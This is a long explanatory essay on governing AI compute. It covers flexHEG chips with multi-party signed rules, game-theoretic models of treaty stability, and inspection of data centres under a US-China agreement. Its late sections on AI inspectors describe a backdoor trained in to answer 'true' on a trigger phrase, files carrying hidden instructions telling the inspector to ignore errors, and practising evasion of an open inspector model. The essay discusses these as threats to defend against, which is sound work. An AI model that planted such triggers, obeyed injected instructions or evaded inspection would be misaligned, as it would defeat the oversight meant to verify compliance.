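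AI chips are awkward to seal because a chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure, and because AI hardware often fails. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, many times because of faulty hardware. They also think states can probably break the best enclosures available today. Early flexHEG chips would therefore still need occasional inspections for tampering, and the inspectors would have to know who owned the chips and where they were.

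David Dalrymple, who developed the original concept, had hoped to avoid this. In his version, chips would enforce their rules by themselves, and no authority would need to know where the chips were or what they were doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that this is probably infeasible, at least at first. One reason is the security problem, and another is that nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough for a chip to check it.

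Chips could more realistically enforce simpler rules, such as a limit on training compute, a requirement to run certain tests during training, or a list of models that a chip may run. A developer could get around even a compute limit by training several models, each below the limit, and combining them into one system. No chip could detect that its model was only part of that system. The combined system would probably perform worse than a single large model, so the limit would still have some effect.

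### How a new rule reaches a chip

Aarne and Petrie use the term "approvers" for the states or groups of states that must sign rule changes. The manufacturer stores each approver's public key in the guarantee processor when it assembles the device. A rule change then goes through six steps:

1. Engineers write the rule as firmware, the low-level software that runs on the guarantee processor.
2. Each approver that agrees signs a digital fingerprint of the firmware with its secret key. If anyone alters the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
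3. The chip's owner downloads the firmware and the signatures, or carries them into the data centre on a disk if the chips have no internet connection.
4. The guarantee processor calculates the fingerprint itself and checks each signature against the stored keys. It ignores unknown signers and counts each approver only once.
5. If at least *k* of the *n* approvers have signed, the processor installs the firmware. Otherwise it keeps the old version.
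6. A clock in the processor counts down the lifetime of the new version. If the lifetime runs out before the owner installs a replacement, the processor locks the chip.

Without the time limit, an owner who disliked a stricter rule could never install it. The processor also has to reject older versions, or the owner could install the new rule, prove it was running, and then switch back.

Petrie and Aarne would allow a different *k* for different kinds of change. Changing a number within a set range might take a simple majority, while replacing the whole system might take a supermajority. An update could also change the list of approvers, so setting the highest threshold for that would be sensible.

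A valid signature shows only that an approver accepted the exact file it signed, so each approver would need its own engineers to read the code and check that it does what the diplomats agreed.

### An example with five approvers

In the simplest arrangement that Aarne and Petrie think would work, every approver must sign a new rule, the rule lasts for a few months, and a majority can extend it. In an example with five approvers, A to E, a new rule needs all five signatures and lasts three months, and an extension needs three signatures. The current rule allows training runs of up to 10²⁶ operations and expires at the end of March. The approvers are considering a new rule that would halve that limit.

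| What the approvers do | New limit | Old limit | What happens to the chips in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five sign the new rule | Takes effect | Expires | They run under the new limit, once their owners install it |
| E refuses, and at least three of the others extend the old rule | Fails | Continues until the end of June | They run under the old limit |
| C, D and E refuse to sign either | Fails | Expires | They lock, or fall back to a baseline ruleset |

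When E alone refuses, it gets the outcome it wanted, because the others will usually prefer the old limit to locked chips. The approver most willing to take risks therefore decides how strict the rules can be, and a larger group is more likely to include one willing to take large risks. A, B and C could pressure E by threatening not to extend the old rule, but carrying out the threat would lock their own chips too.

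An extension needs signatures from three of the five approvers. If three refuse, it fails and every flexHEG chip in the world locks, including those of the three that refused. In general, blocking a vote that needs *k* of *n* signatures takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, which is one for a new rule (5 − 5 + 1) and three for an extension (5 − 3 + 1). Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.

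A lower threshold for extensions would make such a shutdown less likely but would make cheating easier. Suppose all five sign the stricter rule, but A, B and C also secretly sign an extension of the old one. They could keep using the old limit in some of their data centres while D and E obeyed the new one. If an extension needed only one signature, any approver could do this alone.

Chips could prove which version they were running, but a government might claim that some of its chips were lost in transit. Another remedy would be to keep each approver's key inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

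A baseline ruleset, a permanent minimum of permitted computing, would make a deadlock less damaging. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares it to a bill of rights. The chips might still run anything in small clusters with slow outside connections, as well as particular models that the authorities had permanently declared safe. In April, a hospital could keep using an approved model to read scans, but a company halfway through a frontier training run would have to stop.

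The drawback is that nobody could reliably correct the baseline later. If an approved model turned out to be good at helping people make weapons, the chips would keep running it. It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should allow, because giving owners more protection leaves less to govern.

### Vetoes, supermajorities and ratchets

Giving every approver a veto makes it hard to use the rules for political ends. For example, four states could not slow down a type of chip that only the fifth uses. But a veto also delays necessary rules, which is a serious problem when AI changes within months.

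If four of the five approvers were enough to pass a rule, no single state could block it, but four could combine against the fifth, perhaps to make a leading developer share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a rule alone. In a system with ten votes and a threshold of eight, a state would need three votes to do that. If three major powers held three each, everyone else would share the one remaining vote. Small states might do better as a bloc that acts as a single approver. Some governments might still accept a supermajority because it could restrain a state that was becoming too powerful, and they may not know in advance which state that will be.

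Aarne and Petrie also consider the case for letting any approver shut down the whole system. AI development could affect everyone, so perhaps it should need the consent of every major state. This power would be easier to accept if research and everyday use ran on different chips, because a deadlock would then stop only the research.

The approvers could try to limit what their successors may do, for instance by ruling out any update that makes chips report to an authority. A permanent layer of firmware would have to detect such an update however it was written, and nobody knows how to define a "backdoor" or a "kill switch" that precisely. Defining what counts as a rule that unfairly disadvantages one state would be harder still. The approvers might also prefer not to limit their own future choices.

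A ratchet, under which rules can only become looser, would be much simpler to build. Designers could drop the requirement to install updates, since owners would then install only those that gave them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments using a ratchet after a serious AI accident, banning all large computations at first and adding exceptions as they learned what was safe. Owners would not have to fear new restrictions, but regulators could not respond to a new danger or force anyone to repair a security flaw. As training methods improved, even computations below the original limit might become dangerous.

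### How many compromised devices testing would catch

All of these arrangements fail if a state can slip altered devices into production. Aarne and Petrie propose that observers from rival blocs watch the factories, that buyers receive a random mix of devices, and that testers examine a random sample, such as one device in 1,000.

The chance of catching an attacker follows from a short calculation. If testers pick each device with probability *p*, an altered device escapes with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* altered devices escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that testers pick at least one is

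1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1,000 devices have been altered and testers sample one device in every 1,000, the chance that they pick at least one altered device is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, but their footnote wrongly describes the formula as the chance of picking none, which is about 37%.

Sampling is much more likely to detect large frauds than small ones. At the same rate, testers would have a 95% chance of picking at least one device from a batch of about 3,000, but only a 10% chance with a batch of 100. A state that wanted to train a forbidden frontier model would need many altered chips. Aarne and Petrie say that stealing a powerful model may take only one, which testers would have a 0.1% chance of picking.

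The calculation also assumes that the tests always recognise an altered device. If they succeed only half the time, the 63% falls to 39%. A flaw hidden in the design would be worse, because every device would have it and still match the blueprint. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this kind of compromise as the more serious threat from states, since even a very capable state could not feasibly open and alter thousands of chips one by one.

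Aarne and Petrie suggest guarding against hidden flaws by publishing the design and having experts from all sides justify each choice. Rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. That would stop one bloc from secretly loosening the rules on its own chips, but either bloc could build in a way to make its processor disagree, which would lock everyone else's chips.

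### When states would keep to an agreement

Critics of AI agreements say that states would break them to get ahead in the race. Aarne and Petrie answer with a simple model of two rival powers. If both keep to the agreement, each gets an outcome worth 1. If either breaks it, a race begins, which ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. If there is no catastrophe, the side that broke the agreement wins with probability *q*. Winning is worth *W*, and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing. Breaking the agreement therefore has an expected value of *W* × (1 − *d*) × *q*, and it doesn't pay as long as

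*q* < 1 / (*W* × (1 − *d*)).

In the paper's main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. The agreement then holds if the first side to break it has less than a 74% chance of winning. The main text rounds this to 75%, but at 75% the expected value of breaking the agreement is slightly higher than that of keeping it (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125). The main text also describes winning as worth at least 1.5 times as much as the agreement. For the argument to work, this should be "at most", as it is in the appendix.

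The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. The table shows the chance of winning above which a government would be better off breaking the agreement.

| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

A government that valued victory at three times the agreement would race even if its odds were slightly below 50%. But if *d* is greater than 1 − 1/*W*, breaking the agreement is never worthwhile, however good the odds. For a *W* of 1.5, this means a risk *d* of more than one in three.

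Aarne and Petrie base their 10% figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more, and Aarne and Petrie reason that the risk would be higher without coordination. But a government acts on its own estimate, which may be lower than the researchers'.

They also accept that it is unrealistic to treat losing to a rival as equal to a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3, then with a 70% chance of winning and the other numbers from their main example, the value of breaking the agreement rises from 0.945 to 0.9 × (0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.03, which makes cheating worthwhile. So the model shows that an agreement could be stable, but modest changes to its assumptions can reverse that result.

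The same test applies to joining the agreement. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would value the race at 1.08, so it would join only if its rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than that.

### When one state escapes the rules

Aarne and Petrie compare ruleset agreements with verification agreements, in which flexHEG chips would only supply proof of compliance. A ruleset seems harder to break, but its failure could strongly favor one state. Suppose E, one of five approvers, secretly discovers a software flaw that frees all its chips from the rules at once. The other four want to raise the training limit to keep up, but that requires a new rule, which E refuses to sign. They can extend the old limit, which now binds only them, or let it expire and lock their own chips, and E pulls ahead in both cases. Aarne and Petrie concede that even the possibility of this might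 make a ruleset agreement unacceptable to key states.

If four of the five states could approve a new rule, they could free themselves from an existing one without the fifth's signature, but they could also combine against an innocent fifth state. A compromise would be to require four signatures to relax a rule and all five to tighten one. Four states could then abandon a safety rule over the fifth's objection, but that may be better than leaving them stuck with a rule they can't change.

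In a verification agreement, the other side can start racing as soon as it detects a breach, because its chips were never restricted. The cheater's chance of winning might therefore stay close to 50%, which makes cheating worth about 0.68 in Aarne and Petrie's main example. If a flaw in a ruleset raised that chance to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2. They therefore judge verification agreements more stable, if states can detect breaches quickly.

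Verification also has weaknesses. A government could move chips to a secret data centre and report them lost, and nothing in the chips would stop it from using them. If the agreement collapsed, every member would have a large stock of unrestricted chips and could immediately begin a dangerous race. With a ruleset, a state that wanted to leave openly would first have to produce new chips, which would give the others time to respond. Rulesets would also be better if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage. Aarne and Petrie thought this implausible in April 2025, but that assumption becomes riskier the more AI can speed up its own development.

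*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a middle course, in which each state locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed period and proves to the others that it has done so. For example, two states could make six-month commitments and promise to renew them two months before they expire. If one failed to renew, the other would have two months' warning. Neither could veto the other's later choices. A state that found a secret flaw could still cheat, but its rival would remain bound for six months at most. Temporary commitments like these look better than a permanent ruleset, at least until the hardware has survived years of attacks.

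### Testing the defences against abuse

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments could abuse a global system for controlling compute. Their main defence is that several states must consent to each rule. This protects states from one another, but it does little for people whose governments agree on a rule. For example, all five approvers might want to protect their largest developers from small competitors, so none would veto a rule that did this.

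They would also limit enforcement to specialised AI chips and keep it off personal devices, so the approvers would have no control over anyone's phone. But much of the AI people use on their phones runs in data centres, and a rule about which models may run there would still affect phone users.

For licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states should be enough to keep a chip running. With five such states, a company's chips would stop running only if all five refused to sign. This would strongly protect a company that has annoyed one government, but it would protect a reckless company just as well if a single government supported it.

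They argue that verification gives governments no new power to restrict anyone, because the chip's owner decides what to prove and can refuse an illegal demand. The chip does let the owner refuse, but a government can punish an owner who does. It may also demand more proof once proof becomes easy to produce. They suggest that states write limits on the system into their laws or constitutions, which would help mainly in countries whose courts can enforce those limits against the government.

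Finally, they argue that governments convinced of an extreme danger would impose some kind of oversight anyway, and that flexHEG could make it more private and more open. This may well be right about the first rules, but it is less reassuring about later ones, because adding a rule to chips that already enforce others is very easy.

None of these defences would help a company whose chips wrongly blocked a lawful training run. The company might not want to prove its innocence by revealing the details of the run, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could reproduce the fault with a small, harmless program. That would show that the rule is faulty, but in the example above, five governments would still be needed to correct it. They could authorise somebody to grant quick exceptions for single runs, but this would bring back some of the discretion that fixed rules were meant to avoid. A false alarm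 from the tamper sensors could do even more damage, because it might destroy the chip.

### How close the hardware is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates how ready 20 mechanisms are. Some have more than one rating because different versions are at different stages.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection, export controls |
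| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FlexHEG statements about training, counting operations on the chip, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that start only after several parties have signed |

The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are largely in the bottom half of the table. Checking several signatures is easy, and Petrie and Aarne set out the procedure in a few dozen lines of code. The harder questions are who looks after the keys, what happens when a party doesn't answer, and whether the device can survive an attack by a state that owns it. The taxonomy rates the technology for remote shutdown as requiring research and development, but the politics as speculative, because many countries would refuse to buy chips that foreigners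 could switch off.

It also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If they had started in April 2026, the chips would be in place between late 2031 and early 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that flexHEG hardware built into new chips would take about four to eight years to displace older chips at the frontier. Modifying the network cards that connect existing chips could be quicker. They thought a project with a budget of $10 million to $100 million might do that in two to four years if the parts proved easy to integrate.

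A long delay could make the plan much harder to carry out. Governments can demand special hardware in every advanced chip partly because so few companies can make these chips, and China is spending heavily to end its dependence on those companies. A country with its own advanced factories could leave the guarantee processor out of its chips.

Tamper-evident seals and cameras could come sooner, since Petrie and Aarne think adapting existing ones to AI data centres would take only two to ten person-years of work. But seals are useful only if someone inspects them. Physical inspection is also the only verification method the taxonomy rates as deployable now, so any agreement in the next few years would have to rely heavily on people visiting data centres.

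## Inspecting data centres under an international agreement

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips and check their seals, but cannot tell by looking whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. The records that would show this also contain secrets that no government wants to reveal to a rival.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China each promise to declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. This is less restrictive than a ban, because both could keep building more capable models. It might appeal to governments that fear being surprised and doubt that a small lead would last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to sign.

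### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Suppose China declares that 20,000 chips at one site ran a chatbot throughout March. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips ran the chatbot, that it was the version that had passed the agreed safety tests, that the chips ran no other large job, and that China had no undeclared chips doing forbidden work elsewhere.

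Inspectors can check for other jobs by comparing the chip-hours available with those the chatbot used. In March, 20,000 chips provide 14.88 million chip-hours. If the chatbot used 14.5 million of them, 380,000 are unaccounted for. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, those 380,000 chip-hours would allow about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, far below a limit of 10²⁶. But 15 such sites could reach the limit in about a year by pooling their unaccounted-for hours.

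Hidden data centres are harder to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding these sites. Few companies make the chips, while developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many buildings. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites, since several groups of 5,000 chips could train a large model together. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

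### What each side fears revealing

A thief could copy a model's weights onto a few disks and get the result of a training run that may have cost billions of dollars. A data centre's records also contain training methods, customers' conversations and perhaps military work. Daley cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

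Nuclear negotiators faced this problem in 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would help because seismographs could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they could also be used for spying. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

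Daley thinks AI could make the problem worse. Better software can detect more cheating in the same records, but it can also extract more secrets from them, so the inspected state has a reason to hand over less.

### The six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check compliance with an agreement on large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of chips working for months.

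| Layer | What it checks | What it needs | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs that the chips keep of their own work | Chips that both sides trust | Some features are common, but states could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips match the declared work | Extra devices that both sides have examined | Some could fit existing chips, but the strongest need new hardware |
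| Analogue sensors | Whether power use and similar measurements match the declared work | Sensors and a separate, trusted computer cluster | Could fit existing chips, with technical problems still to solve |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | Protection and rewards for staff | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Whether staff give consistent accounts | Access to staff | Could start soon |
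| National intelligence | Any breach that spies or intercepted messages reveal | No cooperation from the other side | States already do this |

Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify an agreement, and several together would be harder to defeat. If three layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a breach, and their failures were independent, a breach would have a 12.5% chance of escaping all three. This assumes that any layer can raise the alarm, whereas in OpenAI's internal monitoring every layer has to flag a breach before a person sees it. Letting any layer raise the alarm also produces more false alarms. If each of six layers raised a false alarm about a state in 5% of years, the state would face at least one in about 26% of years.

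The verification layers that rely on people are the most ready for use, but their value depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. An engineer in a country that jails whistleblowers may stay silent whatever reward a treaty offers. Intelligence agencies can work without permission, but they may be unable to show other countries their evidence without exposing a source.

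Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could replace much of the missing technology by allowing more physical access. One of their more promising ideas is to limit how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow line to the outside. That line could carry text answers but not the data that chips exchange while training a large model. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. The limit would have to fall if developers found ways to train with less communication.

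*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed the scale considered that level not yet feasible.

### Recording now and inspecting later

The most detailed designs of 2026 let inspectors check old work without taking the records away. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every data cable between a group of chips and the outside world. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, builds a full inspection system around them:

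1. The tap copies the traffic and sends the inspectors a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each block. The data centre's owner keeps the data.
2. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner must supply the matching data to a sealed room inside the data centre.
3. At least three separate computer systems in the room check the data against the hashes and repeat the original computation. The owner trusts one system, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last.
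4. All three run agreed software that looks for breaches.
5. If their results match, a very short message leaves the room. The owner sees exactly what the inspectors receive.

Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly. According to Cankaya, the owner can solve this by recording the hardware, software and model it used, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment while a model is answering users.

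The number of checks depends on how small a fraud the inspectors want to catch, and hardly on the number of records. If about 2,300 random checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 90% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the records are false. But in a country with 10 million AI chips, 0.1% of the work could occupy 10,000 chips. Lowering the threshold to 0.01% would take about 23,000 checks. Adding another country would therefore require little extra computing but at least one more sealed room, with guards that both sides accept.

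Cankaya (2026) estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that network taps at a data centre's outer boundary would cost less than 0.01% of its upfront price. For a $10 billion site, that is under $1 million. Checking a training run may also require taps between the chips inside, where far more data flows. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, says many researchers are therefore concentrating on proving that chips only run approved models. Lui warns against focusing mostly on this, because verifying training is harder but would let some training continue under an agreement.

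Other teams are testing individual parts. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip, including some taken while training was hidden inside declared chatbot work. Scher and Thiergart had thought it would be hard to classify work by power use if a state was trying to disguise it. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that repeats computations on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the aim as finding which combinations of evidence survive attack, and at what cost.

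### What an AI inspector would do

An AI inspector is an AI system that examines confidential models, code or records and reports only whether the rules were kept. Ordinary software can compare two hashes, but it cannot judge whether a thousand conversations were part of a fraud campaign or whether training documents teach a model about weapons. Human inspectors could read the material, but they would remember confidential information. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) argues that a model could act as a trusted third party if it kept no memory of earlier cases, could release only permitted information, and was reliable enough for both sides to trust its answers.

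*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a working prototype of an inspector that runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it is running. The inspector searches the owner's files, making up to about 50 requests per question, and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron works at ARIA, which commissioned the flexHEG study.

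Rowstron tested it on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The inspector checked five properties, such as whether the code implemented the system in the paper, and could tell the right code from deliberately mismatched code. This shows the basic arrangement works on ordinary research software, but it is weaker evidence that the arrangement would work against a government that has spent months preparing files to fool the inspector.

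The prototype also can't verify that the files are the ones the owner used. It checks them against the owner's own list of hashes, so a state could present a harmless version of its code and keep the real one elsewhere. Cankaya's network taps would help, because they record hashes during the work.

### Who would build the inspector

If the United States built the AI inspector, China would worry that it had been trained to miss American breaches, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese one. Nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival countries could both trust. Cankaya says they have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody can read them to find out what it will do in every case.

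Both sides can easily confirm that they have the same weights by comparing hashes, but checking how the weights were produced takes more work. The builder could hand over the training data and code, and the other side could repeat randomly chosen stretches of training and compare the results. This would show that the declared data produced the weights, but a few documents in that data might still train the inspector to answer "true" whenever a certain phrase appeared. Cankaya lists detecting such backdoors as an open research problem.

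The three systems in Cankaya's sealed room would not solve this if they all ran the same model, because they would share its backdoor. If each side instead brought its own model, the models would often disagree even if nobody had cheated. Two models that were each right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would disagree on about 46 of 2,300 records.

A jointly built inspector based on a well-studied open model looks like the better starting point. Each side would also test it on breaches the other has not seen. Because the model is open, a cheat could practise evading a private copy. The agreement could reduce this risk by allowing inspectors to re-examine old records with newer software, so a cheat would have to fool future inspectors as well.

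A cheat could also hide instructions in the files, such as a comment telling the inspector to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that no filter can remove all such text without making the inspection worse, and relies instead on a signed record that would later prove what the inspector had read. But the owner holds the readable version of that record, and although a court could order a company to produce it, nobody could easily force the US or Chinese government to.

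### How much a verdict reveals

An answer chosen from four options carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits, which is tiny compared with a model's weights. But a secret cryptographic key may have only 256 bits, so four sessions could in theory reveal all of it. The owner should therefore set a limit for the whole agreement as well as for each session, and keep keys out of the files.

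Counting bits also doesn't measure how valuable an answer may be. An intelligence agency might pay a great deal for the one-bit answer to "Does this laboratory have a model that can find flaws in our submarines' software?" The parties would have to agree on the questions in advance, or let the owner refuse those outside the agreement's scope.

Information can also leak through the timing of an answer. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this into the prototype. In Cankaya's design, a rigged computer could leak one bit by causing a disagreement, because the missing message would be a signal. Cankaya proposes that the parties investigate once such faults reach a set limit.

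Cryptography might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner show that a computation ran as claimed without revealing the data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one older Nvidia chip to prove one step by a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 2,300 checks would take about three weeks. Frontier models are much larger, and existing proofs do not exactly reproduce how AI chips round numbers.

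| Part of an AI inspector | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limiting it to a few possible answers | Works in a prototype |
| Recognising training from power and chip-activity data | Demonstrated, but not shown to withstand deliberate disguise |
| Running it on hardware that rival states both trust | Designs exist, using separate computers instead of a shared trusted chip |
| Finding a backdoor in its weights | Open research problem |
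| Judging subtle breaches in files written to fool it | Depends on more reliable AI |

### When the sides dispute a verdict

Cankaya's procedure treats three kinds of failure differently. If the owner cannot supply data that match a hash, the owner fails the check. If the data match but repeating the computation gives a different result, the owner may have lied or the equipment may be faulty. If the three computers disagree, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins.

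Cankaya leaves the design of the investigation to the negotiators, but insists that it end by attributing the problem to either a technical fault or cheating. The investigation could begin by repeating the test on spare equipment. A joint team of engineers could then examine the disputed record inside the room. As a last resort, the owner could open the inspector's full reasoning, which Rowstron's system encrypts so that only the owner can read it.

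An owner might refuse at that point because the file contains a real military secret. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state will not cooperate. That presumption is fairer to a government that agreed to the procedure than it was to Michigan's benefit claimants, who might never have seen the question. But a rival could exploit it by repeatedly challenging the records it most wanted to read, so random selection should apply to disputes over access wherever possible.

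### What nuclear inspections suggest

Nuclear agencies have already built machines that give inspectors only a pass or fail result. Cankaya describes a computer system called CIVET, which reads radiation from a warhead but withholds measurements that could reveal the warhead's design. Experts from both sides develop its software together, and the hardware is simple enough for both to inspect. A similar system called TRIS uses custom hardware for a single comparison. Both systems perform a narrow physical check, so their errors are much easier to study than those of an AI that reads code.

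Other parties can share control of inspection equipment with its owner. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, host countries own the monitoring stations, but an international body gathers the data and shares it with every member. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew observation aircraft over one another and jointly certified the sensors. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) discuss the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, and warn that a state could hide a backdoor in verification technology that rivals develop together.

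The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization shares its monitoring data with all member states but does not rule on whether an explosion was a nuclear test. Each government judges for itself, and an on-site inspection would need 30 votes from a council of 51. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps most of what its inspectors learn confidential and reports possible violations to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. Sharing the data lets more countries catch an error or a biased judgment, whereas confidentiality makes it easier for a state to admit inspectors. An AI agreement could combine the two by giving every member the inspection verdicts and hashes of the underlying records, while keeping the records themselves in a sealed room.

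Either route can be slow. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the first UN sanctions followed that December. A three-month AI training run would finish long before a process like that did. Daley therefore suggests that a jointly governed technical secretariat compare the records and request access, and that the parties agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and how to respond to one. This would save time, but governments would still have to decide whether to accept a finding. The mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion show why a doubtful result should not automatically trigger a punishment.

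### What the United States and China might accept

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, brings together researchers from China and Western countries. It examines how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that the other side could check. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which could support each other. Visits and interviews seem to belong to the first, cryptographic evidence to the second, and devices inside data centres to the third.

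Shih and colleagues do not identify a package that both governments would accept. They say finding one will take more research, testing, and talks with officials and companies. They present verification as a way to widen cooperation on cross-border risks and to prepare for more capable AI, which may need more ambitious measures.

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. *中美AI “拐点”？*, by China's state broadcaster CCTV (2026), reports that they agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, with a session in November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

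The United States and China may first have to agree on which risks they are discussing. 玉渊谭天 (2026), a Chinese commentary outlet, notes in *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* that Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both "safety" and "security". It says the American side worries more about a catastrophe for humanity, and the Chinese side about specific harms from AI in use. It suggests that the two sides define serious risks, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a country fails to report one. Reporting incidents would not require a sealed room, so it would be a realistic first step, although it would reveal little about work that a state was deliberately hiding.

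In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) also considers definitions critical. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts and advises doing the technical work before an agreement looks likely. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The AI equivalent might be for each country to run harmless work on one rack of chips while the other monitors it with taps. Both sides could then learn how often the monitoring equipment raises false alarms before relying on it to make an accusation.

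### What states without frontier AI could check

Most countries have neither advanced chip factories nor frontier models, but they could still look for large data centres using satellite images, financial records, and data on energy use and chip imports. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines these methods, which can show that somebody is building a large data centre but not what will run there. Any country can also test the models that companies sell to its citizens, though not those that a laboratory keeps for itself.

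A country that hosts foreign data centres has more influence. Daley notes that even an agreement between the United States and China would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. Malaysia, for example, could make inspection a condition for building a data centre and ask for the results.

Taking part in the sealed room would be harder. Cankaya assumes that a state can trust only chips it made itself, and most states cannot make chips that are fast enough. Part of the design eases this problem by having a simple trusted chip pass the heavy computation to a fast, untrusted one, then compare the result with the answer claimed by the data centre's owner. The fast chip never receives the claimed answer, so it cannot fake a match. A country with modest chip-making ability could use this method to check whether a computation took place as declared. It would help less with checking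 an AI inspector's judgment, because there is no claimed answer to compare the judgment with.

If every country had its own computer in the room, more machines could also leak secrets. A group of countries could instead nominate the third party whose computer checks the other two. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) aims to let several verifiers rely on the same protected check. This would cost less than repeating the inspection for each verifier, but they would all depend on the same hardware.

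IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes build verification skills together. This would give them engineers who could examine the inspector's code and question a verdict, but countries without an institute would still need an invitation to join. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would preserve access to current, safe AI while a coalition led by the United States and China restricted further development. Other countries would benefit from that access, but it would not by itself give them a vote on the rules.

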